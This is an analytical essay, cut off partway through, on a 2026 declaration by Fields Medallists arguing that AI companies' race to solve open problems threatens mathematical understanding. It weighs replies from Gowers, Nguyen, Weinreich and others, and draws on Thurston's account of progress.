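# Problem solving as a proxy for understanding: the central argument of the Fields Medallists' 2026 declaration on AI

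## The declaration of September 2026 and its argument

"A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" is a public declaration that 25 Fields Medallists issued on 11 September 2026. It is fewer than a thousand words long. The signatories object to AI companies using unsolved mathematical problems as tests to show what their models can do. Their main reason is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of ...", so a company that pursues only solutions may damage the understanding they were meant to serve.

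### Who signed, and when

The Fields Medal is the highest prize in mathematics. The International Mathematical Union (IMU) awards it every four years to two to four mathematicians aged forty or under, and fewer than seventy people have won it since 1936. The declaration's 25 signatories won their medals between 1978 (Pierre Deligne) and 2026 (Yu Deng). Eighteen of them won in 2006 or later, including all four winners from 2010 and all four from 2022.

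Some medallists did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains his refusal and names Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 medallist, as another non-signatory. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) records that Tsimerman had announced in July that he would take leave from academia to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Not all the signatories were long-standing critics of AI. Terence Tao, probably the best known of them, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before the declaration. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett (2026) describes how his optimism had since turned to concern.

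Tao (2026), who published the declaration in his blog post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, says it grew out of discussions among the 25 medallists over the previous week. He regrets that they had no time for a more consultative process, but says they judged the situation too urgent to wait. *Le Monde* carried a French version the same day as Tao's post, and the medallists invited anyone who agreed with the declaration to sign it. Its website listed more than 7,200 names by 16 September, according to the mathematician M. Levent Doğan in his contribution to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Later that month Weinreich put the figure at 8,000, so nearly all the growth came in the first five days. The signatures show how widely mathematicians shared the alarm, but they are weaker evidence of support for the argument about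 tools and proxies, because the text also includes complaints about plagiarism and rushed announcements, and a person could sign for those alone.

The medallists published their declaration on 11 September 2026, after a summer of announcements about AI and mathematics. On 2 June Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, had set out the values they think mathematical research depends on, the threats AI poses to each, and a long list of recommendations. Sixteen people drafted it over eight months, after a conference in the Dutch city of Leiden, and the IMU endorsed it. Anthropic's model Fable then disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about maps built from polynomials, in three or more dimensions. At the start of August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten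 major open problems, and Lausson (2026), in *L’IA d’OpenAI résout 10 problèmes mathématiques de haut niveau*, described proofs that appeared faster than mathematicians could understand them. On 8 September OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Credit for that solution is disputed. The next day more than a hundred mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics to defend human mathematicians against the effects of AI.

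### The terms of the argument

A proof is a chain of reasoning that shows that a conclusion follows, without exception, from accepted assumptions. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered with a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was an open problem for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. It states that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and that the same is true for every higher power. The answer to an open problem can also be no, and one counterexample may be enough to show it.

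A person can know that a statement is true without understanding why. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. One way to prove this is to check the formula for *n* = 1, then show that if it holds for any *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. Adding the next number, *n* + 1, to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which is the formula for *n* + 1. The reader needs the formula in advance, though, and may finish with no idea where it came from. Another way is to write the sum twice, once forwards and once backwards underneath. Each of the *n* columns adds up to *n* + 1, so the sum is half of *n*(*n* + 1). This pairing explains the formula, and it also works for any other evenly spaced list of numbers. Conceptual understanding, in the sense relevant to the debate, means grasping why a result holds and how it connects to others.

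A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It would accept both arguments about the sum. It can also confirm a proof that no person has followed, provided the formal version states the question people had in mind. The Leiden authors warn that mistakes can enter in this translation between the human and computer versions of an idea.

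A benchmark is a set of tasks that developers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, but the signatories apply the word to open problems, which companies now race to solve as demonstrations. A proxy is something easy to observe that people use to judge or pursue something harder to observe, as a school uses exam marks to judge knowledge. AI researchers use "misalignment" to describe a system that pursues something other than what people intended. The medallists borrow the word for a divergence between the companies' goals and the mathematicians', and later for a gap between what an activity now yields and what it was for.

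### The argument in five steps

The signatories did not write their argument as a list, and its parts lie scattered over several paragraphs. Gowers picks out the sentences about tool and proxy as the principal argument, which seems right, since the rest of the text either leads up to them or draws on them. In order, with the kind of claim in brackets, the steps are these:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding and insight. (Value judgement.)
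2. Solving famous problems has been a reliable sign of that understanding, and a means to it. (Historical claim.)
3. AI companies pursue solutions to such problems as a benchmark for their models. (Historical claim, about recent months.)
4. AI systems can now produce solutions without anybody gaining the understanding that used to come with them. (Historical claim, also about recent months.)
5. Pursuing solutions at speed may therefore turn the tool against the goal. (Prediction.)

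No experiment with an AI model could confirm or refute the opening step. Mathematicians can only ask themselves whether they believe it and whether they act as if they do. It is also stronger than it looks, because the medallists rank understanding above solutions. The Leiden text had put the two side by side, stating that mathematics produces "not only a body of results, but also understanding, clarity, and judgment". Ursula Martin, a member of the Leiden group, made a similar point in a comment in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*: "Mathematics is not just about solving challenge problems." At least one of the medallists, Peter Scholze, had already ranked understanding first when he endorsed the Leiden text. In a statement published by Edinburgh University's School of Social and Political Science, he called human understanding the goal of mathematical research and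 mentioned no other. Howlett's report on the declaration gave a milder version of the ranking, that the goal is "not only to solve problems".

If solutions and understanding are both worth having in themselves, then producing many solutions with little understanding is a gain in one and a possible loss in the other, and someone would have to weigh them. If solutions matter only for the sake of understanding, there is nothing to weigh, and producing them this way is a failure however many theorems are proved. The medallists' phrase about a tool turned against its goal depends on this second view, or something close to it.

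The declaration also makes a bold claim about the past, that solving a famous problem has been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Historians could test this, and a few famous problems with unilluminating proofs would count against the word "certain". In the signatories' account, a solution was a sign that the new methods were worth understanding more fully, which took years of talks, discussions and simplifications and ideally ended in a textbook that a student could read.

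Few people would dispute that the companies treat open problems as a benchmark. Doğan replies "Well, of course" to the whole complaint that corporations have their own goals, and he thinks it naive of eminent mathematicians to have expected anything else. His reply doesn't refute the argument, since an obvious claim can still be a necessary premise.

Their conclusion depends much more on the claim that solutions now come without understanding, which the signatories never quite state outright. They come closest when they remark that AI systems are "increasingly capable of producing the results of such work directly". If every machine-made solution carried as much insight as Wiles's proof did, faster solving would mean faster understanding, and the medallists would have reason to celebrate. The Jacobian conjecture is a fair illustration of their concern. Anyone with some algebra can check Fable's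 counterexample by hand, but, as Weinreich observes, it is much harder to see where it came from. But Tao later published an explanation of the counterexample on his blog and disclosed that it drew on ideas an AI had generated while he was writing. Weinreich takes this as proof that people are being reduced to messengers between machines. It could equally be a sign that AI can supply explanations along with answers when somebody asks for them. In that case, the missing understanding would reflect what the companies choose to ask for, not a limit of the technology. The medallists' argument survives on that reading, because it is directed at the companies' choices.

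The final prediction does not follow from the other four steps alone. Suppose that understanding is the goal, that solutions once signalled it, that companies pursue solutions, and that solutions now come without it. Mathematicians would then have many correct but unexplained theorems and as much understanding as before. For understanding to shrink, or to grow more slowly than it otherwise would, the new way of solving problems has to displace something that used to produce understanding. The signatories hint at what that might be when they write that mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", but they do not specify the mechanism.

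### Tool and proxy

The central sentence calls problem solving both a proxy for understanding and a tool for it, and the missing mechanism depends on keeping the two apart. Problem solving is a proxy because it provides evidence: when somebody solves a hard problem, other people may infer that somebody now understands something new. It is also a tool if the work of solving the problem brings about that understanding. Both ideas appear elsewhere in the text. Famous problems, as "landmarks and lighthouses" against which one can measure progress, are proxies. The problems that supervisors suggest to students mainly to develop their skills are tools, and it hardly matters whether the answers interest anyone else.

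An experiment from July shows that problem solving can fail as a proxy for understanding while remaining a way to gain it. Ronnie Cheng had written a research paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing it gave the same project to Danus, an AI system that proves theorems and writes papers on its own. According to the account Cheng published with Shurui Liu and Guoxiong Gao, Danus had no access to the earlier work and wrote an equivalent proof. Cheng still had what the months of work had taught, but a stranger holding the two manuscripts could no longer conclude from the mathematics alone that it came from a person who understood it. Weinreich, who opens his essay with the case, says that papers used to certify that a mathematician had practised the art in its deepest form and come to a complete understanding of a piece of mathematics.

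Problem solving can fail as a way to build understanding even when nobody is misled. A student who has a language model do the homework has not learned the material, even if the teacher knows the model did it. Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, told 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that undergraduates and new graduate students should struggle through exercises and find their own solutions, and that having a language model at hand is too strong a temptation. The model gives them one answer, and they lose the chance to look at the problem from several sides.

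When problem solving stops working as a proxy for understanding, people need another way to find out who understands what, such as asking a candidate to explain the proof aloud. Better measurement does not help if problem solving has stopped working as a tool for producing understanding, because the understanding is not there to measure. Somebody has to bring back the work that produced it or find a substitute.

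One failure can also lead to the other, and this is probably the best way to fill the gap in the medallists' argument. Suppose hiring committees, funders and journalists keep treating solutions as the mark of a good mathematician after solutions have stopped being good evidence of understanding. A researcher who spends two years on a problem and learns a great deal will then lose out to one who gets ten solutions from a model and learns little, and fewer people will choose to work the first way. Social scientists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

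A separate concern is the loss of unsolved problems. Weinreich points out that mathematicians value a hard problem partly because it leads to more research than an easy one would, so a problem has value while it remains unsolved. Oum Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, described the danger to 정 in farming terms close to the medallists' own. He fears that people who run a language model on a large batch of problems and publish whichever ones it solves will cut off the field's young shoots and leave a wasteland. But mathematicians can still think about a question that a machine has already settled, just as students have always learned from exercises whose answers were at the back of the book. The declaration contains no evidence on how many mathematicians would be motivated to do so.

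### What the signatories hedge, grant and leave out

The medallists write cautiously at the decisive point. Forgetting what problems are for "may turn the tool against the primary goal", and mass production "could" destroy fertile ground. They state that AI has the potential to enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study and understanding", accept that the profession will have to adapt, and say the outcome will depend largely on the decisions of "the humans in control of this new technology". In their opening paragraph, however, they state without qualification that the companies' use of problems as test material "is detrimental to the science of mathematics" and harms mathematicians as a community.

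The declaration partly supports the unhedged claim in its opening. Some of the harms it describes are already happening. Companies rush to announce solutions before anybody has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or cited the people whose earlier work made them possible. These complaints about credit do not depend on the five steps, and they would stand even if every solution were perfectly clear. The loss of understanding is a forecast, so the declaration's cautious verbs suit it better than the opening does.

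Within a month one signatory was speaking of it as an accomplished fact. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, gave a talk on 8 October. AgoraVox's *Intelligence artificielle et Mathématiques* (2026) gives its title as that of the declaration, with "28 days later" added in French. A few days later, IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reported his criticism of OpenAI's mass release of proofs and his warning that it could discourage young scholars. His expertise in the field is reason to take his testimony seriously, but it is one person's judgement within weeks of a shock. A machine can solve a field's open problems without reducing mathematicians' understanding of it.

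The medallists say that the mathematical community, the companies and society must address these issues urgently, but they make no specific demands, such as a pause, a rule about disclosure or a standard for announcing results. The Leiden text had made separate recommendations to individual mathematicians, to professional organisations and funders, to policymakers and to the AI industry. It called for researchers to disclose their use of automated tools, for results to go through peer review, and for governments to regulate the companies and invest in public computing. The two texts are easy to confuse. Park Han-woo, a dean of social sciences at Yeungnam University, explained the medallists' statement to 정 as a call for open disclosure of automated tools and for human responsibility for correctness and citation, all of which comes from the Leiden text.

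One advantage of this restraint is that people who disagree about remedies can all sign a statement without demands. It also fits the declaration's purpose, which Maddmaths!, the Italian mathematics site that translated the text, describes in *Appello delle medaglie Fields* (2026) as raising awareness among mathematicians and stimulating discussion. Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they wasted an opportunity. Universities hire postdocs by their publication lists and departments count papers and citations, and he finds it strange to build institutions that reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. In his view, if people of this standing say that solutions are only a proxy, they should also ask their own profession to stop rewarding the proxy. Tao has since moved in that direction. Lausson (2026) reports in *« Les mathématiques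 sont infinies »* that Tao, in a lecture at Harvard in mid-November, asked that mathematicians no longer be judged by the number of problems they solve.

### From mathematics to other work

The medallists present mathematics as an early case of "a general threat to intellectual work", and describe their community "in many ways, as a miniature version of humanity". The same reasoning applies to many other occupations, where people train for years by producing the things the occupation exists to produce. This training yields both a product and a person who understands the subject and can ask new questions about it. As long as only people could make the product, nobody had to decide which of the two mattered more. AI systems, which build on a vast body of earlier human work, can increasingly deliver the product without anyone gaining that understanding.

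The signatories name no other profession and offer no evidence from one, and only part of their argument applies to other professions, because its first step is a judgement about mathematics in particular. A patient wants a correct diagnosis and a town wants a bridge that stands, and neither cares much whether anyone gained insight along the way. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind and the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, makes a similar point about navigation. Finding longitude was once a great scientific problem that attracted enormous effort and large rewards. Nobody mourns the lost skill now that satellites do it for people with no expertise.

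Longitude is a favourable case for Nguyen, because sailors wanted to know where they were and astronomy was a means to that. The medallists hold that in mathematics understanding is the goal and solving problems is the means. Anyone who wants to extend their claim to law, medicine or engineering has to establish whether the same is true in each field. The point about training applies more easily to other fields. Even if a hospital's only aim is correct diagnoses, it still needs some doctors who can recognise a wrong one, and until now doctors have learned to do that largely by making diagnoses themselves.

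## Whether understanding is the main goal of mathematics

The medallists rank understanding above solutions, and the rest of their argument depends on that ranking. The best-known statement of this idea is William Thurston's 1994 paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 for his work in geometry, was replying to a proposal by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that mathematicians recognise speculation and proof as separate roles.

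### Thurston's account of progress

Thurston objected to the proposal's assumption that mathematicians make progress by proving theorems. He asked instead how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and he measured their success by whether their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively" about the subject. A proof can do that, and so can a well-chosen definition or a new explanation of a known idea. He thought mathematicians would make more progress if they valued all of this work and put less weight on credit for theorems.

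In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used an enormous computer calculation to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof caused a good deal of controversy, which Thurston took as evidence that mathematicians wanted to understand why four colours are enough. He thought doubts about the result had little to do with it. He also described people new to computers who print a table of the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find they have no use for it, because they never really wanted a list of answers. These are one mathematician's impressions of his colleagues, though he was well placed to form them.

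Thurston treated understanding as something a person can keep adding to. His example was the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes. A student can think of it as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what appears under an ever stronger microscope. He listed seven such ways of thinking, added a "37th" from advanced geometry, and saw no reason for the list ever to stop. Mathematicians can therefore never finish understanding the derivative in the way they can finish solving a problem. The differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear when they are written as formal definitions, so checking a proof with a proof assistant cannot show whether a person has all seven or only one.

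### Knowing that and knowing why

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) trace the difference between knowing that a statement is true and knowing why to two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps, which is all that Lean checks. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, explain to other experts, connect with what they already know and use in further work. Mathematicians seldom needed this distinction in the past, because people had to grasp some of the ideas behind a theorem before they could write an enormously complicated logical proof of it. AI systems may be able to write such proofs without grasping those ideas.

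De Toffoli and Duede apply the distinction to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI released a Lean formalisation together with a manuscript that appears to contain the corresponding informal argument. The two philosophers call the formalisation a genuine and important contribution, but say that OpenAI has provided an answer and that a real solution must also be intelligible. They wrote this four days after the announcement, which is very little time for anyone to understand such a proof.

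The medallists' conclusion also depends on how they define a solution. If a solution had to be intelligible, solving a problem without understanding it, which is what worries them, would be impossible by definition. They use the word in its ordinary sense of a correct answer with a proof. That seems the better choice because it leaves open how much understanding a particular solution brings.

De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that certainty matters too. An argument can convey a grand idea and still fail to establish that the result is true. Jaffe and Quinn had used one of Thurston's theorems, about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, as an example of a major insight whose incomplete proofs could hold other people up. (Thurston rejected this portrayal.) Thomas Hales had a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, that experts could follow in outline but could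 hardly check. He started Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof, partly to make sure it was correct. Mathematicians evidently will work hard to establish that a result is true even when they already understand much of why it is.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston noticed that experts relied on results for which no written proof might exist. He was suspicious at first, but when he asked, people could explain the result or send him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge lives mainly in the minds and social ties of the people who work on a topic, with documents in support. Whether a proof is intelligible therefore depends on the audience. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture, and for other parts it was the reverse. He also thought that if one person proved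 every theorem in a field, those theorems would be wasted unless other people learned them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, shows that a whole community can now know a theorem is true without understanding its proof. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) recounts the events. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis, and released about seventeen million lines of Lean code. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proved the standard statement. Mathematicians then had public grounds for accepting the theorem, but they still had to work out why the argument succeeds, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

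### Gowers, Tsimerman and the problem-solvers

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agrees with much of the declaration. He accepts that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve, as he did when he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem as a boy. But he does not fully accept that understanding comes first. He set out his own view about 25 years ago in "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", an essay that distinguishes problem-solvers from theory-builders. He summarises it as describing a spectrum, from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and regard conceptual understanding as a very important means of doing so, to those who mainly want conceptual understanding and regard solving problems as a very important means of achieving it.

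The medallists' sentence about tool and proxy describes only the second group. Gowers worries that readers will take it as a ruling on the right attitude, and he thinks it more or less is one. He does not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is "wrong". In his view the variety has been good for mathematics, at least until now. Part of the reason is that different branches call for different aptitudes, according to an extract from the older essay in MacTutor's *Quotations Timothy Gowers*. In algebraic number theory, for instance, progress often comes from combining many existing results, so a researcher needs a wide knowledge of other people's work.

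A mathematician's temperament does not determine which side they take in the present dispute. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Corfield (2007) used Gowers's essay to explain why the taste shown on Tao's blog differed from that of his own blog's more theory-minded readers. Corfield warned that the labels need care, but his comparison puts Tao nearer the problem-solvers, and Tao still signed the declaration.

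Gowers says his attitude is very close to that of Jacob Tsimerman, who puts the problem-solver's case more bluntly. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman grants that truth and beauty are there when a mathematician steps back, but says that close up "you just want to win". As a graduate student at Princeton, he spent eight months reading theory, grew increasingly anxious, and begged his supervisor, Peter Sarnak, for a problem. In May 2026 he wrote on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving, and that they might not want to do mathematics any more if the problem solving disappears.

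The declaration refers to "the primary goal" without specifying whose. If the medallists mean the goal of every mathematician, Tsimerman is a counterexample. If they mean the purpose of mathematics, his motives don't settle the question, because a person can pursue one thing and serve another. De Toffoli and Duede borrow a version of this distinction from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who separates the aim of a game, which is to win, from people's reasons for playing it. People playing Twister try to win, for example, but few play for the sake of winning. Tsimerman's career shows something similar in reverse, since he wanted to win and his work increased his colleagues' understanding. In 2018 he, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe proved Griffiths' conjecture, and the framework they developed gave other mathematicians a new way to show that certain spaces have hidden algebraic structure.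 Sarnak calls him both a problem solver and a theory builder.

Mathematics may have more than one purpose. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, follows Thurston in calling understanding the purpose of mathematicians, but adds in brackets that the facts themselves also have great value. The declaration that Tao published notes that modern science and technology depend on mathematical tools, and many tools work well for people who do not understand them. Tao had been less categorical in a public lecture in July, covered in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He listed several reasons for doing mathematical research and doubted that anyone had a complete list, which he said mathematicians had not needed when progress towards one goal usually meant progress towards the others. With AI, they can pursue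 one goal at the expense of the rest.

This looser claim is easier to defend than the declaration's, and Gowers's objection does not count against it. It requires just that understanding is one of the goals of mathematics and that solutions cannot replace it. But if the medallists dropped the word "only", they would have to weigh the understanding at risk against the solutions gained.

### Truth without comprehension

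In Proofs and Prompts, his reply to the declaration, the Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen grants that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he disagrees about how much this should worry anyone. He argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed repeatedly, from geometric constructions through symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proofs. He also cites the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen regards AI systems as the next step in this progression.

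The classification is a weaker precedent than it looks. No single person understands all of it, but each part had human authors who could answer questions about it, so mathematicians understood it in Thurston's collective sense. A long machine proof may at first have nobody who can answer such questions. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret these proofs, and thinks that having to do so will usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. If he is right, he and the medallists want much the same outcome, but disagree about whether it will happen if the companies don't change what they are doing.

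Nguyen also points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, so building on a formally verified machine proof would be nothing new. Individual mathematicians do work this way, as the young Thurston noticed, but he could ask an expert. An expert who vouches for a theorem can also explain the method to someone who wants to adapt it to a new case. Lean can replace the expert's assurance that the theorem is true, and is probably more reliable, but it does not explain the method.

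Nguyen's boldest objection is that understanding is, in some sense, a luxury. Nature is full of things people do not understand, and anyone who believes that mathematical truths exist independently of human minds, as Platonists do, should welcome a machine that finds more of them. The history of the André–Oort conjecture, a statement about special points in certain geometric spaces, gives this some support. By 2010, according to Quanta Magazine, a group based in France had proved it assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Trustworthy confirmation of that hypothesis, even with no explanation, would have completed their proof. Nobody had this, so Tsimerman, Jonathan Pila and others worked for another decade along a different route, and Tsimerman applied tools from that work in a different field. The bare answer would have been valuable, but it would also have removed much of the reason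 for a decade of fruitful research.

### Practice as an end in itself

Weinreich argues that practicing mathematics is an end in itself and that the act of solving a problem matters more than the solution. He does not make understanding the main goal either. He writes that a competitive athlete's job is not quite to win but to play the sport well. He supports his view with the habits of the profession. Mathematicians are invited to speak about whatever they last proved, however minor. Graduate students must write good papers but may choose the subject. A problem's importance often puts people off competing to solve it.

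These habits suggest that mathematicians are not trying to produce as many important answers as possible. They are weaker evidence that practice is the goal, because a talk on a minor theorem also spreads understanding. The habits also don't hold for everyone. As his last chance at a Fields Medal approached, Tsimerman gave up what he calls fun side projects for work he thought the judges would value.

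Weinreich credits his view to Thurston, but it only loosely matches what Thurston wrote. Thurston described a joy in doing mathematics, but he denied that people do it "solely for its own sake", since they also want company and appreciation, and he said that what they produce is human understanding. Weinreich also appeals to understanding when he objects to machine-written papers. He argues that people miss the understanding that comes from writing, which he calls an irreplaceable step. By his own standard, doing mathematics without learning anything would be a poor sort of practice.

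Sinclair (2026), in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, holds that the freedom to be curious is good in itself and needs no discovery, talent or depth of purpose to justify it. A person may think about a question for ten minutes, try a ridiculous example or ask a machine what happens, and then move on. This premise does not support Weinreich's call for total opposition to AI in mathematics, because if curiosity needs no justification, a curious person may use a machine too.

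Just before the declaration appeared, Tao (2026) described on Mastodon how children compete to name the largest number, until one of them realises that adding "plus one" beats any answer. By then they have more or less discovered why there is no largest number. An adult who interrupts with a short lecture on infinity gives them the result but defeats the purpose of the game, which for Tao includes exploration and learning as well as fun. De Toffoli and Duede see some sense in telling mathematicians to keep playing, as chess players did after computers overtook them, but they call this advice an unnecessary retreat because it accepts that mathematics is a game people can lose.

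### What remains of the argument

For people who put understanding first, the medallists' argument still holds, but the harm they fear is avoidable. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted in Understanding AI, imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be overjoyed and would start asking questions at once. Understanding would flourish there even though every problem was already solved. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, argues similarly about the Langlands program, a vast network of conjectures that links number theory to other fields. Even if AI had settled every problem in it, he writes, calling number theory "solved" would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry. On this view, the danger is that solutions come without explanations,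 or that too few people want to study them.

A committed problem-solver might find Litt's library bleak. Someone who wants to be first to the answer loses that chance as soon as a machine's answer is announced, and good explanations, proper write-ups and careful citation cannot restore it. This person and the AI companies both want to solve the problem first, so they are rivals, and the companies are winning. "Misalignment" is therefore not quite the right word for their quarrel.

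If mathematical truth is valuable whether or not anyone grasps it, as Nguyen's Platonist holds, then solving problems faster is a gain, and the declaration's remaining objections are mostly about credit and plagiarism. If the goal is to practice mathematics, machines can do harm even when they explain everything perfectly, because they take away occasions to work things out. People can still work on solved problems, though, so the greater threat to practice is losing paid time and colleagues who share an interest. Thurston observed that most mathematicians struggle to stay excited about a subject without such colleagues.

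If problem-solvers leave mathematics, everyone else could lose out too. The solvers on Gowers's spectrum seek understanding because it helps them to solve problems, but others also benefit from what they come to understand, as with Tsimerman's work on Griffiths' conjecture. A person can therefore share the medallists' fear for understanding while rejecting their view that it comes first. The fear assumes that problem-solvers will leave in large numbers, and there is still little evidence that they will. Tsimerman has cut back his own research and stopped taking graduate students, but his reasons include concern about AI safety and his students' careers, and what he wrote about other mathematicians is a forecast.

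## Why solving problems used to be a good sign of understanding

The medallists claim that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". This can be checked against what mathematicians learned from the problems they solved. If the claim was never true, companies that pursue solutions cannot have broken the link between solutions and insight.

### Why a rare proof carried information

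In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) uses "proof scarcity" for the period when proofs of open problems were rare and hard to produce. He expects proofs to become abundant. During the period of scarcity, a problem usually became famous because good mathematicians had tried it and failed. They had already applied the methods everyone knew, so a person who finally solved it had almost certainly found an idea the others lacked. That person could then explain the idea in seminars, teach it to students and try it on other problems.

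Solving a problem used to be safer evidence of understanding because people are slow. An essay carried by Planet Musings (2026), a site that collects posts from mathematics and physics blogs, compares the search for a proof to exploring a branching tree. Human mathematicians have time for only a few branches, so they must be good at judging which ones are promising. A language model can try a great many unremarkable ideas until one works. The essay cites the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as a proof that such a search would be unlikely to find. The problem asks how many points a many-dimensional grid can hold without three of them lying on a line. The new bound was far better than the old ones, the method was unlike anything the essay's author had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly began looking for further uses for it.

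How strongly a solution indicates a new idea depends heavily on how often people without one fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 mathematicians each make a serious attempt at a hard problem. Fifty have a substantially new idea, and one in ten of those succeeds, which gives five solutions. If each of the other 950 has a one in 10,000 chance, they add about 0.1 of a solution, so about 98 per cent of solutions come with a new idea. Now suppose those 950 get an easy method that works one time in ten. They produce 95 solutions, so 95 per cent of all solutions come without a new idea, even though the people with new ideas succeed as often as before. In both cases, 45 of the 50 people with a new idea fail.

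Scarcity explains why the solver had a new idea, but other people learned it partly because the profession required solvers to explain their work. Sophie Huiberts, a mathematician whose guest post appeared on Tao's blog, writes in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that whoever proves a theorem must at least explain what they did and say which steps are new. She adds that journals send back papers that fail to do this, conferences reject them, and the ideas stay out of the canon until somebody fixes the exposition. So a published solution was good evidence of shared understanding partly because editors and referees rejected unexplained ones.

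Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, wrote a guest post on Tao's blog on 13 September with a title that begins "Deep theorems were scarce and difficult". As Stange and Harriss summarise it in *Illustration beyond Proof* (2026), she argues that theorems gradually became the main measure of success, used to decide jobs and prizes, although they had always stood in for understanding, which is harder to measure. Theorems worked as a measure because few people could produce them and those who did had thought deeply, but AI has removed the scarcity.

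Kra's account doesn't explain why the profession judged people by their theorems rather than by their definitions or explanations. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, suggests that an outsider can see that a problem was hard and that somebody solved it, but that it may take decades to see whether a new concept is valuable. As an example, he invents the "Goedecke set", which contains every whole number whose digits add up to a prime, and asks who cares. The preference for theorems was also partly a convention. Stange and Harriss quote the historian Frédéric Brechenmacher's verdict that "Drawing was knowing" at Gaspard Monge's École Polytechnique in Paris, which required its students to draw by hand.

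### Goals that used to move together

Tao's essay grew out of his July lecture and sets out a partial list of the community's goals. In paraphrase:

- solve open problems, pure and applied;
- develop new theories, structures and techniques;
- understand the world;
- build and sustain a community of mathematicians;
- train the next generation and let them guide the subject;
- add to a shared, cumulative network of knowledge;
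- create works of lasting beauty.

Tao says these goals used to be positively correlated. In his example, someone solves a hard problem with a new technique, other researchers take it up, they train students in it and write textbooks, and the theory turns out to be useful elsewhere. One or two of the goals could therefore stand in for the rest. He doesn't rank the goals, and conceptual understanding in the medallists' sense isn't listed separately, though several of the goals would be hard to achieve without it.

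He had held a version of this view for years. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, an interview from 2024, he said that mathematicians who pursue beauty, technical power or applications tend to arrive at the same mathematics. He gave the example of curved geometry, which began as a theoretical exercise and which Einstein later needed for general relativity. But he added that convergence can take time and happens only when a subject is healthy. These observations come from his work in many fields, and neither the essay nor the interview measures the correlation.

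The mood of the profession is indirect evidence that solving problems used to be a good sign of understanding. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman describes researchers reacting to proofs on the scale of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He writes that advances this large would normally have caused straightforward excitement, but researchers now feel fascination mixed with unease. When a great theorem served every goal on Tao's list, mathematicians could celebrate it without asking which goals it had met.

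### What mathematicians gained from Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Nobody has found that proof. He did leave an argument that settles *n* = 4. That leaves only the odd prime exponents to prove, because a solution for *n* = 15, for example, would also give one for *n* = 3.

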